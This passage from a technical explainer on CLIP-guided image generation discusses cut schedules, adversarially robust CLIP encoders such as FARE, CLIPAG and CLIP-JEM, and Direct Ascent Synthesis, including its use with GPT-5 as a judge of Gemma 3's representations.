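FlexIT also starts from a photograph and decodes every picture with VQGAN, so the gain may differ in size for Disco Diffusion, which starts from noise. When Couairon and colleagues optimized pixels directly, the photographs gained high-frequency artifacts while their subjects hardly changed. The penalties may be partly responsible, since they discourage drawing a new subject. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), which optimizes pixels from scratch, reports only a marginal benefit from ensembles.

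Some of FlexIT's failures would probably occur with any mixture of CLIP models, because every encoder trained on captions from the internet can learn to give high scores to written words and double meanings. When the task was to turn a French horn into a sax, FlexIT wrote the letters "sax" into the picture. It also put a butterfly on the head of a Shih-Tzu that it was supposed to turn into a papillon, a breed of dog named after the French word for butterfly.

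### Whole-picture views first, close-ups later

Small crops encourage repeated subjects. To counter this, Dango233 contributed a method to Disco Diffusion in December 2021 that divides the views into two kinds. Overview cuts contain the whole picture, padded with black bars to make it square. Inner cuts are random square crops whose sides range from CLIP's input size to the shorter side of the picture.

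The default schedule keeps the total at 16 per batch and changes the mix:

| Part of the schedule | Overview cuts | Inner cuts |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | 12 | 4 |
| Last 60% | 4 | 12 |

A diffusion model determines the layout while the image is still mostly noise. At that stage, crops that contain only sky contribute at most a quarter of each encoder's loss, so they do less to push the image toward a second lighthouse. By the time inner cuts make up three quarters of the views, less noise remains and the sampler mainly adjusts details.

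Those details depend on the inner cuts. At the default size of 1,280 by 768 pixels, an overview cut merges about 33 pixels into one, whereas the smallest inner cuts reach CLIP at full resolution. Each of the smallest cuts covers only 5% of the picture, and the average inner cut covers about 28%.

In htoyryla's copy of the code, the 12 early overview cuts are copies of the same shrunken picture, and the library that alters them applies one random flip, rotation, shift and color change to the entire batch. The cuts differ only in faint noise, with a standard deviation of about 4 brightness levels out of 255. Within a batch, they mostly give the whole picture more weight and offer little extra protection against adversarial textures. That protection has to come from the inner cuts and from the new random alterations the program draws for each batch and each encoder. Later in the run, the four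 overview cuts are the picture itself, a gray copy, a mirrored copy and a mirrored gray copy.

Majesty Diffusion puts even more emphasis on the whole picture. It uses eight overview cuts and no inner cuts for the first half of the schedule, then four of each. Its pictures start at 256 pixels wide and inner cuts must be at least 224 pixels wide, so even an inner cut contains most of the picture.

Users could change the schedule, and some found that too many small inner cuts broke the picture into a mosaic. This agrees with the reasoning behind the defaults, but it is again a judgment by eye. FlexIT's crops always kept at least 80% of the picture, so its measurements are not evidence of how well the schedule prevents repetition.

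## Robust CLIP encoders: changing the scorer instead of the search

A robust CLIP encoder is a CLIP image network trained further so that small changes to a picture hardly change its vector. The programs described so far used CLIP's weights unchanged, except for GLIDE, which used a CLIP trained for noisy images. With a robust encoder, an optimizer can produce recognizable pictures by adjusting pixels directly, without a generator. Augmentation still improves those pictures, and the retrained encoders are less accurate on ordinary photographs.

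### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning alters each training image to mislead the encoder, then trains the encoder to correct its response. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called FARE.

1. **Attack.** The program looks for the small change that moves the image's vector furthest from where the original CLIP put it. It takes ten gradient steps and may change no pixel value by more than ε, which is 2/255 or 4/255.
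2. **Correct.** It adjusts the encoder's weights so that the changed image's vector moves back toward the original one.

Written as a formula, the program solves

min over f′ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f′(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖² ]

Here f is the original image network, which stays fixed, f′ is the copy being trained, xᵢ is a training image, δ is the change, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

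The loss has to compare f′ with the original network. If f′ only had to give the changed and unchanged image the same vector, it could give every image the same vector. The allowed changes include zero, so the loss is small only if untouched images keep roughly their old vectors. CLIP's text network therefore still matches the new encoder, and a programmer can swap the encoder into a CLIP-guided program without changing anything else. The fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, without labels, and about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

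An older method, TeCoA, uses the ImageNet labels. Its attack lowers the score of the correct class name relative to the others, and its training step raises that score again. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this doesn't account for text outside the ImageNet classes, so it can badly distort how the encoder represents other subjects.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

A model has perceptually aligned gradients if the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels looks to people like a meaningful change to the image. For the text "a cat", following such a gradient might strengthen ears and whiskers. Ordinary CLIP's gradient looks like noise, with visible blocks from the vision transformer's patches.

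Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. At any photograph, they split the gradient g into two parts at right angles. One part, g_on, points toward other plausible photographs, and the other, g_off, points away from all of them, as invisible grain does. If the program adds faint random noise with standard deviation σ, the model's output changes by g · u, where u is the noise, and the average of the squared change is

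σ²‖g‖² = σ²‖g_on‖² + σ²‖g_off‖²

The share that comes from implausible directions is ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖², which is also the share of the gradient that points in those directions. A model that responds little to implausible changes must therefore have a gradient that points mostly in plausible directions.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training should suppress g_off in particular, even though the attack can use any direction. They consider a simpler kind of robust training, which adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the usual loss. The penalty can shrink g_off without raising that loss, because the training images don't differ in those directions, whereas shrinking g_on makes the classifier worse because it needs some of g_on to tell cats from dogs.

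Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. As they strengthened the robust training, the classifiers first became less sensitive to implausible changes, while their sensitivity to plausible ones stayed about the same. Their gradients also came to resemble those of a diffusion model. With still stronger training, the classifiers became insensitive to plausible changes too, and both their accuracy and the resemblance declined. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way, and they did not test CLIP.

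If the explanation carries over, a robust encoder partly substitutes for a generator prior. BigGAN and the diffusion denoisers filter CLIP's gradient after CLIP has computed it, and a robust encoder's gradient needs less of this filtering.

### CLIPAG

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, were the first to fine-tune CLIP for this purpose. They trained on captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet. Leaving out the comparison with other captions in the batch, their objective is

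min over f′ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5 of (1 − s′(x + δ, t)) ]

where s′ is the CLIP score computed with the new encoder and t is the image's own caption. The limit of 1.5 applies to the total length of the change, and equals about one brightness level for every value in a 224-pixel image. They kept it small because they wanted better gradients, not strong protection, and feared that harder training would make CLIP forget much of what it had learned.

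The attack used to train robust CLIP encoders lowers the scores of good matches, while an adversarial texture raises the score of a bad one. The training can still help against textures, because a small image change of length ε can lower or raise the score by at most ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Reducing the largest possible fall therefore also reduces the largest possible rise, at least near the training images.

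They also tried averaging ordinary CLIP's gradient over noisy copies of the image. This made the gradients somewhat more meaningful, but less so than the fine-tuning did.

To compare the encoders, Ganz and Elad put CLIPAG into CLIPDraw, which draws with strokes, and made drawings for 100 prompts with and without augmentation. Two held-out CLIP models then picked the best-fitting prompt for each drawing. The table shows how often they picked the right one, compared with 1% for guessing.

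| Encoder | Augmentation | ConvNeXt judge | ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentation, drawings made with ordinary CLIP were no more recognizable to the judges than random ones, which agrees with what Frans and colleagues had seen by eye. Switching to CLIPAG without augmentation made the drawings much more recognizable, but adding augmentation to ordinary CLIP helped more.

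The overlap between CLIPAG and augmentation depends on which model judges the images. Scored by ViT-H/14, CLIPAG added 31 points without augmentation and only 2 with it, which suggests that augmentation already provides nearly all of the same benefit. Scored by ConvNeXt, it added 17 points without augmentation and 21 with it, which suggests no overlap. Some of CLIPAG's gain could also come from shared training data, if the baseline was the OpenAI model used in CLIPDraw's own code. CLIPAG started from weights trained on LAION-2B, the dataset also used to train the ViT-H/14 judge.

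### Pictures from bare pixels

CLIPAG also made pictures without strokes or a generator. Ganz and Elad explain in the supplement that the program draws random 16 by 16 pixel images from a simple statistical model of small photographs, enlarges them, and starts from the one that best fits the prompt, usually a few colored blobs. It then optimizes the pixels for 1,000 passes, using random crops and FuseDream's DiffAugment to make the views.

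The program used no penalty on roughness. The blobs weren't essential either, since pure noise also led to meaningful pictures.

On 100 COCO captions scored with ViT-H/14, the pixel images averaged 0.368, while VQGAN images averaged 0.334 with ordinary CLIP guidance and 0.343 with CLIPAG. The pixel images were much less like photographs than these scores suggest. On 30,000 captions, their FID was 42.3, worse than the 35.5 that Ganz and Elad list for AttnGAN and far worse than GLIDE's 12.2. Ganz and Elad attribute this to CLIPAG's tendency to produce colorful, cartoonish pictures, which don't resemble COCO's photographs.

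CLIPAG's images also contained words from their prompts, written out as text, including "fiesta", "town" and "tower". There is no reason to expect robust training to prevent this, because it makes the encoder ignore changes too small to see, and large letters are plainly visible.

### Training on the optimizer's own output

The fine-tuning only covers images close to real ones, but a search that starts from noise spends most of its time far from them. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tried to address this with an encoder called CLIP-JEM. During training, they repeatedly start from noise and optimize an image to score high with the current encoder, then train the encoder to score that image below the real image for the same caption. They also keep the adversarial loss.

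They compared CLIP-JEM with a new CLIPAG of the same size and architecture, using 30,000 COCO captions. An ordinary ViT-B/32 supplied the CLIP scores.

| Encoder | Augmentation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 | 0.303 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 | 0.334 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 | 0.317 |

CLIPAG still needed augmentation. CLIP-JEM achieved a better FID without it, in only 50 steps. Training on the optimizer's failures therefore seems to have corrected something that the adversarial loss had not. CLIPAG's augmented images still scored higher on text match, which Ganz and Elad think is because augmentation produces unrealistic images that fit the text very closely.

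A smaller CLIP-JEM, a ViT-B/32, had the highest CLIP score of the paper's encoders, 0.345, with an FID of 68.3. The model used to compute the CLIP score is also a ViT-B/32, so the high score may partly reflect weaknesses the two models share.

They also attacked random noise directly, changing each value by at most 2/255. Ordinary CLIP's score for the noise rose from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as its score for successful edits by Imagic, an image-editing program. CLIP-JEM's score rose from 0.091 to 0.096.

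### The 2025 inversion tests

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied FARE and TeCoA to several CLIP models and examined what images an optimizer would produce when guided by each encoder.

The first test optimized a gray image, without augmentation, until its vector matched a photograph's, and repeated this for 100 photographs. It then used DINO, a network trained on images without captions, to compare each reconstruction with its photograph. Reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had an average cosine of 0.99 when scored by CLIP itself, but 0.07 when scored by DINO. The DINO score was 0.43 for reconstructions from the FARE encoder and 0.49 for those from the TeCoA encoder. These DINO scores are good evidence because DINO is not a CLIP model.

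The second test generated images from text. Without augmentation, ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the robust encoders produced recognizable people, paintings and objects. The researchers then repeated the test with augmentation, following CLIPAG's setup. They ran the Adam optimizer for 1,000 iterations with an initial step size of 0.1, and at each iteration scored 32 views of the image. Each view had its color altered, its position shifted and a random square erased.

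With the augmented views, ordinary CLIP produced interpretable images, and the robust encoders produced better ones with much less high-frequency noise. The researchers judged these images by eye. The runs with and without augmentation used different optimizers, and the run without it limited how far the image could move from gray, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement in ordinary CLIP's images.

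Augmentation and robust training therefore overlap, since each can make an unrecognizable result recognizable, but neither replaces the other. This may be because they protect against different changes to the image. FARE and TeCoA train encoders to resist changes of up to 4/255 per value, a Euclidean distance of at most about 6 in a 224-pixel image. The search without augmentation could move the image a distance of 100, starting from a gray square that resembles no training photograph. Augmentation works anywhere along that path, but it only penalizes patterns that a shift, a color change or an erased square disrupts. Faint noise that survives all three can remain, and robust training apparently removes much of it.

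### What robustness costs

Robust encoders are worse at recognizing ordinary photographs. The 2025 study measured the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B model on ImageNet and 13 other image datasets, before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy on the 13 datasets when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | 13 others | 13 others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
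| Ordinary CLIP | 71.8% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 62.6% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

TeCoA lost less on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, and more on the other collections. The latter loss probably matters more for making pictures from arbitrary prompts, because an encoder that confuses two subjects can't reliably guide an optimizer toward either.

Training with a smaller attack radius lowers performance less. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA, a program that answers questions about images. LLaVA's average score over four tasks was 76.2 with ordinary CLIP, 71.1 after FARE training at a radius of 2/255, and 65.0 at 4/255.

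Later work has narrowed the gap. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports average accuracy on clean images 2.5% above FARE's. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gets more robustness by fine-tuning on web images with their captions, as CLIPAG did. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and uses several views of each input image to counteract the attack. It reaches 66.6% accuracy on clean images and 36.8% on attacked ones, averaged over five datasets. These results are for classification, so they don't show which method would produce the best images.

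Robust training improved performance on clean images in one task, judging image similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tested encoders on image triplets for which people had chosen which of two images looked more like the third. The ordinary ConvNeXt-B matched people's choices 87.2% of the time, the FARE version 90.6% and the TeCoA version 92.3%. The researchers suggest that robust training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. Robust encoders may therefore measure similarity better even though they classify objects less accurately.

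### Standard CLIP in late 2025

Most programs still use ordinary CLIP models, which remain easy to fool. In *FoCLIP* (November 2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned images to score about 0.66 on average with a standard CLIP model, roughly twice what a real image scores with its own caption. The tuned images could keep much of the original picture's appearance, whereas earlier attacks produced noise.

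The high scores depended heavily on color. When Chen and colleagues converted the tuned images to grayscale, the scores fell by 63% on average, compared with 8.5% for untouched images. A detector based on this difference was 91% accurate, but they didn't test it on images also tuned to score well in grayscale. Disco Diffusion's grayscale views would also penalize a pattern that works only in color.

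## Direct Ascent Synthesis: pixels again, split across many resolutions

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes a method that makes pictures by changing pixels directly, guided by unmodified CLIP models and without an image generator. Each picture is a sum of 224 components, from a single pixel up to full size, and the optimizer adjusts them all at once. The sum can produce almost any picture, but it makes broad shapes much easier to reach than fine grain. Fort and Whitaker judged the results from example images. In 2026 another group applied the method to a different kind of model and used GPT-5 to identify what the pictures showed.

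### The sum of components

The picture x is

x = ½ + ½ tanh(U₁P₁ + U₂P₂ + … + U₂₂₄P₂₂₄)

Here P_r is a grid of r by r cells with three color values each, and U_r enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels. The tanh function maps the sum to between −1 and 1, so every pixel value is between 0 and 1. When all the components are zero, the picture is a uniform gray.

On each pass, the program makes 32 views of the picture. It shifts each one by up to 56 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 brightness levels out of 255. This is four times the average noise level in the widely copied VQGAN+CLIP code. Three ViT-B/32 models score the views, and plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.2 updates every component. A run takes only 100 passes but uses at least 3,200 different views.

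BigGAN's inputs and CLIPDraw's strokes gave the optimizer far fewer numbers to adjust than a picture has pixel values. Direct Ascent Synthesis gives it about 75 times as many, with 11,314,800 numbers across 224 grids for a picture of 150,528 values. The largest grid alone could produce any adversarial texture that a search over bare pixels could, so any protection from summing the grids must come from how it changes the optimizer's steps.

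### Why broad shapes move further

Near mid-gray the tanh only halves each step, so we can leave it out. Let g be the gradient of the CLIP score with respect to the sum. As with BigGAN's inputs, the chain rule means that one step of size η changes the sum by

η (U₁U₁ᵀ + U₂U₂ᵀ + … + U₂₂₄U₂₂₄ᵀ) g

With bare pixels, only the last term would remain, and the picture would move along g itself.

A coarse pattern fits on more of the 224 grids than a fine one, because a grid needs at least two cells per cycle, one for the light part and one for the dark. Stripes that repeat 4 times across the picture fit on the 217 grids that are at least 8 cells wide. Stripes that repeat 100 times need at least 200 cells, which leaves only 25 grids. If each grid that can hold a pattern changed it by the same amount, an equally strong gradient would change the coarse stripes 8.7 times as much as the fine ones.

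The actual difference is larger, because U_rᵀ sums the gradient over all the pixels a cell covers. Each cell of an 8 by 8 grid covers 784 pixels. For a pattern that the grid can represent well, component r contributes about (224/r)² times as much movement as the full-size grid. Adding up these contributions gives the following.

| Cycles across the picture | Grids that can carry the pattern | Movement, relative to bare pixels |
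|---|---|---|
| 4 | 217 | about 6,500 |
| 16 | 193 | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 25 | about 28 |

Only the ratios matter, since the learning rate sets the overall size of a step. The coarse stripes move about 230 times as far as the finest ones. The figures are approximate because enlarging a grid blurs patterns nearly as fine as the grid can hold.

For all but the finest patterns, halving the number of cycles roughly doubles the movement. A gradient that contained every frequency equally would thus produce a step whose amplitude falls in proportion to frequency, and whose power falls with its square. Photographs have about the same spectrum, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out. They had used the same sum of resolutions half a year earlier, and they report that the images it produced had a spectrum like that of natural images. (A caption in their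 paper calls the spectrum "white-noise-like", apparently by mistake.)

The paper also reports that in a picture optimized toward "a photo of a nuclear explosion", the values in component r were roughly proportional to 1/r, which fits the calculation. A noise-like gradient would have this effect, because the sum of n random values grows with the square root of n. A cell in component r covers (224/r)² pixels, so its gradient should be about 224/r times that of a single pixel.

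Gradient ascent changes every number whose gradient isn't zero, so it can't change just one component. This is why the optimizer changed all of them, though Fort and Lakshminarayanan remark that it could have changed only the full-size one.

Like the frequency-based parameterization in *Feature Visualization*, the sum changes only how soon each kind of pattern appears. A run of 100 passes probably stops before the finest patterns have grown much, and a much longer run might let them catch up. The optimizer also matters, because Adam gives every number a step of about the same size, however small its gradient. It would therefore remove most of the advantage from a cell's area and leave something closer to the ratio of 217 to 25.

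Fort and Whitaker acknowledge they have no theory of why the method works. The calculation explains why broad shapes come first, but not why those shapes form a lighthouse, since a few colored blobs could conceivably fool CLIP as well.

### Two ablations by example

Fort and Whitaker show the effect of each ingredient with pictures made in three stages. Optimizing the pixels alone produced noise. Adding augmentation and several CLIP models produced some structure, and then splitting the image across many resolutions made it coherent.

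Fort and Lakshminarayanan had run a similar test on one prompt, "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". They used OpenCLIP models and 300 steps, and added one ingredient at a time:

1. Pixels at full resolution gave an image that looked like pure noise.
2. With random noise added to the views, they could glimpse some structure, but the image was still mostly noise.
3. With random shifts as well, they could make out the shapes of Cambridge buildings.
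4. With all resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, the image became fully interpretable.

Augmented pixels do better in the third picture than in CLIPDraw's comparison, where they produced only textures. Here, random shifts and noise already made the subject recognizable, and splitting the image across resolutions then cleaned it up.

Both ablations leave out one combination, the sum of resolutions without augmentation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write as if the sum were enough to make an image look like its prompt, with noise and shifts helping further, but they don't test this with their four pictures. They also added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the last one's contribution might have looked different if they had added it first. The people who judged the pictures knew the prompts.

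They did use held-out judges in a related experiment, where they optimized pictures against seven ImageNet classifiers instead of CLIP. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two commercial models that can describe images, what the pictures showed, and got the right answer in all eight cases.

### A rival group's measurements

Fort and Whitaker found that using several CLIP models helped only "marginally". They also judged this by looking at pictures, and measurements by D'Orazio and colleagues contradict it. D'Orazio and colleagues compared Direct Ascent Synthesis on 10,000 COCO captions with their own method, which optimizes a small network that represents the picture. They also ran the method from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, which optimizes pixels at a single resolution with random geometric changes, color changes and noise.

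| Method | FID | CLIP score | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels at one resolution | 140.1 | 0.614 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 0.227 | 5.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 0.369 | 8.4 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | 72.5 | 0.386 | 9.5 |

Using three CLIP models instead of one lowered the FID by 40 points (lower is better). On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, the FID fell by 59 points, from 220.5 to 161.1. An ensemble may therefore help a good deal across thousands of captions even if the difference is hard to see in a few good examples.

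The single-resolution method reached a CLIP score about twice that of a photograph with its own caption, but had the lowest Inception Score. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adversarial textures that survived the augmentation would produce this pattern. Direct Ascent Synthesis scored much closer to real photographs.

With a single CLIP model, however, Direct Ascent Synthesis had a worse FID than the single-resolution method, so summing resolutions evidently doesn't guarantee pictures that resemble photographs. The two programs also differ in other settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the resolutions, and D'Orazio and colleagues had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. The single-model version's averages are also oddly far apart, at 0.227 on COCO and 0.381 on Flickr30k, although the captions in both describe everyday photographs.

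A version of their own method that started from random weights, without using real photographs, still had an FID of 92.7. Separating coarse structure from fine detail may therefore work at least as well in a network's layers as in a stack of grids.

D'Orazio and colleagues also found that Direct Ascent Synthesis makes nearly the same picture every time it runs on the same prompt. The variance of the pixel values between runs was 0.006, compared with 0.045 for their own method. If every run starts from the same gray, only the random shifts and noise can make the results differ. With three CLIP models, a picture took 45 seconds on a workstation graphics card.

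### Models that fail, and pictures that spell

Some CLIP models produced no good pictures, and Fort and Whitaker couldn't explain why. Lee and Chang had a similar problem with ViT-L/14. These failures make it harder to treat the pictures as evidence about CLIP models in general. If the method fails with one model, that model may have learned less about how things look, or the optimization may suit it badly.

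The pictures can also contain words from the prompt. The sum of resolutions does not prevent this, because it favors broad, high-contrast shapes, including large letters. Fort and Whitaker therefore use a negative prompt, as CLIPDraw had, but with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" instead of "Words and text". Both penalties still rely on CLIP, but the new phrase may be a better target because captions containing it presumably accompany many pictures of documents on the internet.

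### How much of this was new

Most of the techniques in Direct Ascent Synthesis would have been familiar to people writing CLIP image-generation notebooks in 2021. VQGAN+CLIP had already followed the gradient of CLIP's score averaged over shifted, noisy copies of the image, and Disco Diffusion had combined several CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker credit VQGAN+CLIP as a forerunner.

They also credit Whitaker's software library, *ImStack*, which represents a picture as a stack of layers at different resolutions. Its documentation explains that changing one pixel hardly affects the picture, so optimizing pixels is slow and gives noisy results, while changing a value in a low-resolution layer affects a large area. One of its examples uses CLIP to make "A watercolor painting of an underwater submarine". Whitaker put a demonstration, *CLIPRGB-ImStack* (johnowhitaker, 2022), online in March 2022.

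According to *ImStack core*, the library by default adds up four layers, from 32 to 256 pixels wide, and passes the sum through a sigmoid function. This is nearly the formula of Direct Ascent Synthesis, since

½ + ½ tanh(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2y))

and the right-hand side is the sigmoid of 2y. The main difference is the number and range of the layers. ImStack's smallest layer can already carry 16 cycles, so the library has no preference among patterns coarser than that. With 224 grids, the optimizer moves a pattern of 4 cycles nearly five times as far as one of 16.

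Fort and Whitaker's contribution was therefore partly one of degree, but they also drew a different conclusion from the pictures. Notebook users wanted good pictures and didn't mind where they came from, while Fort and Whitaker present theirs as evidence that a model trained only to match images with texts also contains the knowledge needed to generate images. VQGAN+CLIP could not have shown this, because its decoder had learned from photographs. A sum of grids favors broad shapes, but it contains no information about what a lighthouse looks like, so that information has to come from CLIP.

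### GPT-5 as a held-out judge

The same property makes the method useful for studying other models. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, including Fort, applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that answers questions about images. Gemma 3 turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one per patch, then processes these together with the text in 34 layers. Wybitul and colleagues wanted to know how early in this process the word "octopus" and a picture of an octopus have similar representations.

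For each concept and layer, they proceeded as follows.

1. **Represent the word.** They recorded Gemma's internal vector for the word at that layer, and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words.
2. **Represent the picture.** They averaged the vectors of the picture's patches, after subtracting the average for a plain gray image. Patches that matched the word, and patches near the center, counted for more.
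3. **Optimize.** They used Direct Ascent Synthesis for 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the two.
4. **Ask a judge.** They showed the picture to GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, and asked for a one-word guess at what was in it. They collected ten answers per picture, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each one named the concept.

The extra weight on the center encouraged a single object instead of scattered fragments. It began narrow and widened during the run.

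Their pictures were 448 pixels wide, and instead of a grid for every size they used 23, from 448 cells wide down to 8 in steps of 20. All 23 can carry a pattern of 4 cycles, but only three can carry one of 200 cycles, so the preference for broad shapes remains. The augmentation was weaker than in the original. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the largest shift, still 56 pixels, was now an eighth of the picture's width. They also optimized against one model at a time.

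They tested 105 concepts and asked GPT-5 two versions of the question. The easier version named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" The table shows how often GPT-5 recognized pictures made from layer 1.

| Category (number of concepts) | Category named | Category not named |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons (4) | about 70% | almost never |
| Animals (10) | over 50% | about 45% |
| Activities (10) | about 50% | about 15% |
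| Celebrations (6) | about 30% | almost never |
| Objects (10) | about 25% | about 25% |
| Famous people, nationalities, tasks for a language model (25) | almost never | almost never |

The result for animals is the most convincing, because nothing in the harder question suggests an animal and a judge guessing blindly would almost never say "octopus" or "giraffe". But there are only ten animals, so each one accounts for ten percentage points.

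Naming the category helps some concepts far more than others. Wybitul and colleagues argue that blind guessing can't explain the high rates, since most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. That argument doesn't hold for seasons, because a blind guess among four would be right about a quarter of the time. A white or orange tint might also be enough to suggest winter or autumn. With the harder question, a clear image can be marked wrong, since a viewer who has to describe a picture of winter in one word may well say "snow".

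Recognition also doesn't always mean that the picture depicts the concept, because many pictures contained the word itself, even at layer 1. Wybitul and colleagues used no negative prompt to discourage this and didn't count such pictures, but they note that GPT-5 often relied on the lettering when it recognized objects and cities without a hint.

A more serious concern is that GPT-5 may recognize things that people don't. Wybitul and colleagues say that people would not easily recognize many of the pictures GPT-5 named correctly, but they didn't test human viewers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already shown that models and people can see very different things in the same picture. They used the sum of resolutions to alter a picture of Stephen Hawking toward the music video "Never Gonna Give You Up", and GPT-4 identified its singer, Rick Astley, in the result. The preference for broad shapes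 thus helps a pattern transfer between models, whether or not people see the same thing in it. By the definition used for CLIP art, a picture that only models can recognize is still an adversarial texture.

Recognition by another model is enough to answer the question Wybitul and colleagues were asking. If GPT-5 recognizes the octopus, the information that produced the picture must have been in Gemma's vector for "octopus", because neither the gray starting image nor the grids contained it.

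A failure, however, may mean that Gemma doesn't connect the word with its appearance at that layer, that the search stalled, or that the preference for broad shapes excluded the kind of picture that would have worked. The rates are therefore lower bounds on how often Gemma makes the connection.

At layers 15 and 20, GPT-5 recognized almost nothing. Wybitul and colleagues had also compared Gemma's vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs. A better defense against adversarial textures wouldn't help there, because the target itself favors noise over fruit.

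Yet those layers still held the information. When they took the single best-matching patch of each photograph instead of the average over all patches, the words still matched the right fruit. When they repeated the animal test on InternVL 3 8B, a model from a different family, GPT-5 still recognized the pictures from the middle layers.
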